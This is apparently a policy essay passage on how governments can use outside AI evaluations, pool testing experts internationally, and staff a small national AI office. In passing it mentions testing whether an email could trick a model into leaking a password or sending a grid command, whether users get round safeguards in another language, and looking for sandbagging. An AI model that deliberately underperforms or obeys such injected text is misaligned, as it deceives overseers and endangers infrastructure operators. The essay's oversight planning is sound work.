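Limits on access are easier to overlook. An evaluator may have only a week, or may see only the version of a model with its safeguards on. Its report can describe the tests accurately and still mislead readers, so the evaluator should state what it asked for and didn't get. The developer also needs some say over the text to protect sensitive details, but it could remove those from the public version while the evaluator sends the full report directly to the regulator.

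Legal authority alone doesn't solve these problems. The Boeing engineers made decisions for the FAA, and under FAA rules they were supposed to be free of undue pressure, but they still worked for Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended letting the engineers speak directly to FAA experts without fear of reprisal. Auditors of AI developers would need the same protection.

The accuracy, scope and independence of outside assessments matter more as governments turn to private auditors. In 2026, Illinois and California moved towards private audit, as did the White House in its accord with AI companies. An outside audit could give a short-staffed government access to skills it lacks. But if developers can freely choose, pay and replace their auditors, audits will share some of the weaknesses of credit ratings. An auditor may also check only how a company manages its AI work, as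 ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers do.

Authorities that rely on outside assessments can also come under pressure. Hepher and Plucinska reported that in January 2026 President Trump threatened to withdraw certification from Canadian business jets and impose extra tariffs unless Canada approved several American models. Guillermet would not comment on the dispute but said that certification "has to remain a technical job". An AI regulator that depends on a larger country's institute could face similar demands to accept the institute's results.

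### When relying on others is still better

Replacing a foreign institute with domestic staff can reduce protection. If the institute misses 20% of hazards and an office replaces it with its own beginners, who miss 50%, the office gains control but misses more hazards. Using the beginners alongside the institute would help, as the table shows, but only if someone could tell their correct warnings from their false alarms.

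The FAA's engineers were too remote from the work on MCAS to assess it independently, so the agency needed to do more itself. But it also had very few experts in how pilots interact with automated systems, and some of its engineers knew little about important parts of the aircraft. Reviewing more documents in-house without hiring or training people might have slowed approvals without improving decisions.

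Duplication also uses up scarce experts. Suppose two teams could test two new models, each model has one serious hazard, and each team has a 20% chance of missing the hazard in a model it tests. If both teams test the first model independently, there is only a 4% chance that both miss its hazard, but nobody tests the second model, so on average 1.04 hazards go unnoticed. If each team takes one model, the average falls to 0.4.

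Having both teams check the same model makes sense when its hazard is much worse than the other model's. The second team lowers the chance of missing the hazard in the first model from 20% to 4%, or 16 percentage points. Testing the other model instead would lower the chance of a miss there from 100% to 20%, or 80 points. The second check is therefore the better use of the team only if the first hazard would do more than five times as much harm as the second. If the teams use similar methods and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that threshold rises to ten times.

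An error about whether an AI model helps people make a biological weapon could do far more harm than an error about fraud, so a second test with different methods may be worth the staff time. For less serious risks, an office might do better to read one good report carefully and spend the remaining time on something nobody has tested.

EASA could spend more than 20 months reviewing the 737 MAX because the aircraft stayed grounded while it worked. A developer may replace an AI model several times in that period, so an AI office will usually have to choose a few assumptions to check, starting with those that the whole safety argument depends on. The FAA's 24 engineers couldn't have repeated the work of 1,500 people at Boeing, but they could have reviewed the MCAS documents themselves instead of delegating them.

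## How should the work be divided between national offices and a shared international body?

Most governments will never employ enough specialists to test every new frontier model, and if they all tried, they would compete for the same people. They could instead share the cost of one testing team and each keep a small national office. Leaders of about 30 countries have backed exploring an international institution for AI, but they haven't decided what it would do or who would work for it.

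### What pooling could save

If twenty countries each want a testing team of 25 people, they need 500 specialists in total. If they instead share a team of 100 and each keep five people in their national office, they need only 200. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how large such teams should be.

The saving depends on how many countries join. With *n* countries, separate teams need 25*n* people and the pooled arrangement needs 100 + 5*n*. With five countries, both need 125 people. Each country after the fifth increases the saving from pooling by 20 specialists.

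Pooling would also save money. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year per technical employee, a team of 25 would cost each country $8.75 million. Under pooling, a country would pay $3.5 million, half for its own five specialists and half for an equal share of the joint team.

The calculation assumes that the countries mostly need the same tests. Kenya and Norway could largely share a test of whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen. But Kenya would also need to test whether users can get around the model's safeguards in Swahili, and Norway whether the model can attack the software that runs its dams. If each country needed 15 specialists at home instead of five, the total would be 400. At 20 each, pooling would not reduce the number of specialists needed.

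The calculation also assumes that developers would give the shared team access to their unreleased models. If they refused, the countries would have 100 testers with no unreleased models to test, and twenty national offices too small to take over the work. Separate national teams would reduce this risk slightly, because a developer might give one or two of them access, as Anthropic did when it let AISI test Mythos.

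Finally, every government has to trust the shared team's results. If five of the twenty kept full teams of their own as well as paying for the shared one, the total would rise to 300 specialists. They might have good reason to, because a mistake by a single shared team could affect every country. The countries could instead put part of their saving into a second shared team of 50 with different methods, which would bring the total to 250, half of the original 500.

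Even 100 specialists would be hard to find for a shared team. AISI, the largest national institute, has only slightly more than 100 technical staff. A team that recruited from national institutes would mostly transfer existing experts, which would be worthwhile only if they then served more governments than before.

### The call from Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal for international oversight of frontier models. The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

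1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN member states should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross capability thresholds.

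The first request would increase the demand for experts, because somebody would have to test every new frontier model before its release. The second comes closest to pooling experts. The third does not specify whether the new institution would employ testers itself or only approve tests done by others.

The 22 people who signed at the launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Nine more countries joined soon after, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, which doesn't name them. Five of the ten members of the international network of AI institutes were on the launch list: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU. Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not. France's absence is surprising, since President Macron's government had asked the UN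 Security Council to take up AI that month, but France could be one of the nine later signatories.

According to Anews, Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Other leaders have suggested different models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a global body for "technological stability". Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, wanted the UN to consider a framework convention like the one on climate change and an institution to set technical standards.

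The US government opposes all of this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the Security Council on 23 September that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator" (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). After agreeing to a hotline with China for serious AI incidents, President Trump said he would rather not cooperate more closely because the US was far ahead. China didn't sign the call either, but The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China accepts international oversight within the UN.

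Many analysts doubt that a standards body would achieve much without the American and Chinese governments, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek account of Wall Street Journal reporting. The countries pushing for one mostly use AI developed elsewhere. But some American developers want global rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the Security Council that countries could work together on systems for evaluating AI progress around the world. Such companies might voluntarily give a shared body access if the American government let them.

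### Should governments enforce existing law first?

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks the call is a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that companies can carry on as before during the years it takes to negotiate a worldwide agreement. He said the EU and the US could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, and by making developers liable for harm. He expects that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end irresponsible behaviour (cash.ch).

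The history of the IAEA supports his point about time. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and it began work in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most countries to accept inspections of all their nuclear material, took effect only in 1970. An international AI body on a similar timetable would come too late for the models that developers release in the next few years.

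But enforcement needs experts too. To show that a developer was negligent, a prosecutor has to explain which precautions a competent developer would have taken. The EU unit that enforces the rules for frontier models has about 40 people. Existing law is also less useful to countries like Kenya and Moldova, which have little leverage over American companies. Governments can enforce their laws while they negotiate, but the same few specialists may have to work on both.

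### What has happened since September

Stubb and Støre held an online follow-up meeting on 28 October. Leaders from 31 countries took part, and experts from interested governments will now look at ways to make AI safer and at possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most concrete proposal, which was that interested countries could start a pilot scheme for securely sharing reports of AI incidents, including near misses, as aviation does.

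The Paris call of 9 November cites the Finnish-Norwegian initiative as part of its groundwork. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards and tools. The French group CeSIA says the declaration lacks force, and it sets no shared limits on risk (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Later that month Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, up from six countries and ten companies at the start. He also argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they can sell in a market (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

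Macron was speaking by video to a summit in Barbados, where the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with independent oversight (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). At the close, he called on them to begin discussions. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep pressing member states to act.

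None of these steps has given an international body a budget or a testing team. Wong's pilot could start soonest because it requires neither a treaty nor access to unreleased models, but it would still need people who can work out what went wrong.

### Could a body like the atomic agency hire the experts?

The IAEA has about 2,500 staff, including roughly 300 inspectors, and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year, more than a third of which pays for inspection work. An AI team of 100 would be small by comparison, and at IFP's rate its staff would cost about $35 million a year, excluding computing power. But the US pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, and an AI body that the US opposed would have to operate without such a contribution.

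A shared body that used the UN's common salary scale, as the IAEA does, could compete with national institutes for staff. The UN sets the scale by comparison with the best-paid national civil service, in practice that of the United States, and most staff pay no national income tax on their salaries. In recent years a senior specialist in Vienna has earned very roughly $130,000 to $170,000 a year after the UN's internal deduction, while AISI's best-paid researchers take home about $120,000. The body could not compete with developers that offer $1 million, a problem the IAEA rarely faces when it recruits from nuclear plants and laboratories.

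The IAEA usually hires professional staff for three years at first and normally keeps them for no more than seven, though it makes exceptions. Seven years is longer than the EU AI Office can keep its temporary or contract staff. That limit might suit AI researchers, whose knowledge goes out of date quickly and who may want to return to industry or a university. But a shared AI body with the same limit would regularly lose its most experienced testers.

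Under the IAEA's statute, competence comes first in hiring, but the agency must also consider how much each member contributes and recruit "on as wide a geographical basis as possible". AI safety researchers are concentrated in a few countries. If an AI body applied such a rule loosely, it could hire mostly from those countries and lose some of the trust that pooling expertise depends on. A strict geographical quota would leave posts empty. A body that hired only citizens of its member countries would exclude much of the field if the US stayed out.

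Countries under inspection can reject individual IAEA inspectors. In September 2023, Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group working there, according to the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi. If developers' home governments had the same right over AI testers, they could keep out the people most likely to find a problem.

The IAEA's inspectors can also measure plutonium by weight, and the agency treats eight kilograms as roughly the amount a country would need for a first bomb. AI offices have no comparable unit for a model's ability to help an attacker. The Finnish-Norwegian text mentions capability thresholds but doesn't define any, so specialists would have to agree on some before the new institution could decide when to call governments together.

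AI offices could most easily copy the IAEA's practice of borrowing staff and laboratories. Governments lend it experts and continue to pay their salaries. It also sends dust samples from nuclear sites to a network of approved laboratories in member countries, using codes so that the laboratories don't know where a sample came from. A shared AI body could likewise coordinate tests that national institutes run on their own premises, so it would need far fewer than 100 testers of its own. It could sometimes give two institutes the same model without telling either about the other.

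### A smaller institute outside the UN

Governments that don't want to wait for the UN could set up an institute among themselves. European countries did this for weather forecasting in 1975, when they founded the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which now has 23 member states. The centre runs computer forecasts for the whole globe, which would be expensive for each country to produce alone. National weather services add local observations and knowledge, and decide for themselves when to warn the public about a storm.

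A similar institute for AI could copy what has worked at AISI. It could pay salary supplements, hire people of almost any nationality and put its main office in a city where researchers already live. The institute wouldn't need worldwide support, because in the illustrative calculation above, pooling reduces the number of specialists needed once there are six members.

| | UN agency on the atomic model | Institute set up by a smaller group |
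|---|---|---|
| Pay | UN common scale | Members choose, and can add supplements |
| Nationality | Competence first, but with a wide geographical spread | Members can open posts to anyone |
| Time to set up | Probably several years | Shorter, if a few governments agree quickly |
| Who can use the results | All members, in principle | Members, and others if it publishes |
| Main weakness | Needs broad agreement, which the US opposes | Fewer countries to pay, and less legitimacy with those outside |

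A small group would have political problems. At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised "exclusive small circles" in technology. He was talking about an American-led supply chain scheme, but he might say the same about an AI institute made up of rich democracies. Countries outside the group would also depend on what it chose to publish.

Access to models is a harder problem because AI developers don't have to share anything with the institute, whereas national weather services already share their observations. Developers that signed the Paris call might agree to testing. If they refused, the European Commission could use its legal powers to appoint people from the institute to evaluate a model on the EU market. But the Commission would then control the results, and confidentiality rules could keep them from members outside the EU.

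Judged on hiring alone, the smaller institute looks like the better choice. A UN body would be more useful for jobs that need nearly every country to take part but few testers, such as collecting incident reports and calling governments together. Both could exist, with the UN body using the institute's tests as one of its sources.

### What a country can't give away

Whichever body does the testing, each government needs a core capacity, which is the minimum expertise it must have at home to use outside assessments well.

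Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation likewise expects companies that run nuclear sites to be "intelligent customers" of their contractors. A power station can pay an outside firm to analyse cracks in a reactor, but its own staff must be able to specify the work, supervise it and judge the result, and the station remains responsible for safety. The IAEA's safety standards apply a similar principle to regulators, which can take outside advice but must keep enough competence to make informed decisions.

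A government can't simply buy this competence when it needs it. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal explained why in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), a study of how companies learn from research done elsewhere. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and use it, and argued that this ability depends largely on what its people already know. A company's own research therefore helps its staff understand other people's discoveries as well as make their own.

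Cohen and Levinthal gave two warnings that matter for a small AI office. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later miss important developments because its staff no longer know enough to recognise them. And a single expert who follows outside research isn't much use if colleagues can't understand what the expert tells them.

Their evidence came from research spending by American manufacturers, so it doesn't show how well regulators judge reports. But the reasoning probably applies to regulators too. An official who reads evaluations but never runs one will gradually lose the ability to tell a good one from a bad one.

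A government needs its own people for five tasks. For example, an electricity regulator might have to decide whether to let control-room staff use a new AI model.

The national office's first task is to pose a question specific enough to test. An institute can test whether an email to a control-room operator could trick the model into revealing a password or sending a command to the grid, but no institute can say whether the model is "safe". To pose the specific question, someone in the national office has to understand both how such attacks work and what the operator will connect the model to.

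Somebody then has to judge whether a reassuring test result is reliable, by checking for faults such as too few attempts or a test environment unlike the real one. The work also requires local knowledge, because a foreign tester may not know that two power companies use the same old software, or that staff mix two languages in their messages.

The regulator must also decide whether the risk found in testing is acceptable, because a foreign institute has no authority to do so. If a test shows that an attack succeeds once in 500 attempts, the decision depends on how much damage a blackout would do and what the law permits.

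The last task is responding to an emergency. If attackers use a model against hospitals in several countries on the same weekend, every government will call the shared team at once. Pooling saves staff partly because countries don't all need help at the same time, but in a worldwide incident they would. Each country therefore needs someone of its own who can tell hospitals within hours what to disconnect, without waiting for a full explanation.

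### An office of twelve

A small country might do all this with twelve people, including the five testing specialists from the pooling example. The posts below are one possible arrangement.

| Post | Number | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Head of office | 1 | Makes or recommends decisions; needs a technical background |
| Evaluation engineer | 1 | Runs tests and checks other people's code |
| Statistician | 1 | Checks samples, scoring and uncertainty |
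| Cybersecurity specialist | 1 | Judges tests of hacking and prepares for attacks |
| Biologist with laboratory experience | 1 | Judges tests of help with biological weapons |
| Specialist in safeguards and model behaviour | 1 | Looks for weak safeguards, sandbagging and loss of control |
| Language and local-use analyst | 1 | Finds out how people in the country use models |
| Infrastructure liaison officer | 1 | Knows the hospitals, power companies and banks |
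| Lawyer | 1 | Sets out the office's powers and the grounds for its decisions |
| Incident manager | 1 | Runs drills and leads the first response |
| Partnership manager | 1 | Negotiates with other institutes and follows changes in their work |
| Information security officer | 1 | Protects confidential reports and models |

This office would get most of its evidence from others. It would rely on the shared body or a foreign institute for full tests for biological and cyber risks, on international panels for reviews of the science, and on shared rulebooks for reporting formats. It would download free testing software instead of writing its own.

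A national office with five specialists might have 50 person-months a year after holidays and training. Fully assessing twelve major releases, at ten person-months each, would take 120, so the office can't do this for all of them. Carefully reading outside assessments of all twelve, at two person-months each, would take 24. Of the remaining 26, the office could spend six on spot-checks, eight on tests in local languages and against local systems, and eight on practice with open-weight models, and keep four for incidents.

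Cohen and Levinthal's argument suggests that practice time keeps the office's reading useful, even though it may seem dispensable when the office is behind with that reading.

A national office should begin a spot-check with the claim that matters most. If an institute concludes that a model is below the danger threshold for hacking because the model failed the hardest tasks, the office can ask for just the records of those tasks. Its engineer can check them for broken tools or attempts that ended too early. If the model is public, the engineer can also rerun a few tasks with more attempts, though usually with the safeguards on.

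The office can check the scoring by rereading a random sample of records. Suppose an automated judge has scored 1,000 records and got 5% of them wrong. If staff reread ten, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If they reread 60, the chance is about 95%, so finding no mistakes would suggest that the error rate is probably below 5%. The office has to choose the sample itself, because an institute that chose it might leave out records that the judge may have scored wrongly.

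Even with five specialists, the office is vulnerable to losing one. If the biologist resigns, nobody else can properly judge a biological test. The office could arrange in advance to call on a university researcher, or to share a specialist with a neighbouring country that has the same problem. The partnership manager should treat the biologist's vacancy as urgent, since national recruitment can take months.

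### What to ask of a source assessor

The office should agree terms in advance with the institutes it relies on. The most important term is access to full reports, including methods, failed tests and sample records, plus a note of anything the institute asked the developer for and didn't get. The agreement should list the people who can read the reports, as WHO's agreement for medicines does. It should also specify what the office can quote to a court or to a company it wants to restrict.

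The institute should tell the office within a few working days if, for example, it finds an error in its test, loses access to the model, or learns that the developer has added a tool that makes the old results unreliable. The 30 days that WHO allows for medicines would be too long, because a developer can update a model overnight. The institute should also tell the office when it plans to stop covering a subject, ideally months ahead.

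The office should get assessments of its most serious risks from two institutes, and the agreement should let it show one institute's report to the other for a second opinion. The second institute is most useful if it has its own access to models and uses different methods.

Continued access during a dispute will be the hardest term to obtain. A trade quarrel between two governments could end their technical cooperation, or a developer could pressure an institute to stop sharing. The agreement could let the office keep every report it has received, require the institute to finish and deliver tests it has begun, and require either side to give 90 days' notice before ending the arrangement. The institute would still report serious dangers during the notice period.

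None of this would override a government order like the one that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, so the office still needs stored copies and a plan for making decisions without new reports.

A large institute may see little reason to accept such demanding terms from an office of twelve people. The office can offer things the institute lacks, such as tests in its country's language, records of local incidents, or a specialist on loan for six months. Several small countries could also jointly negotiate one agreement with the same terms for each, as the signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian call could do now.
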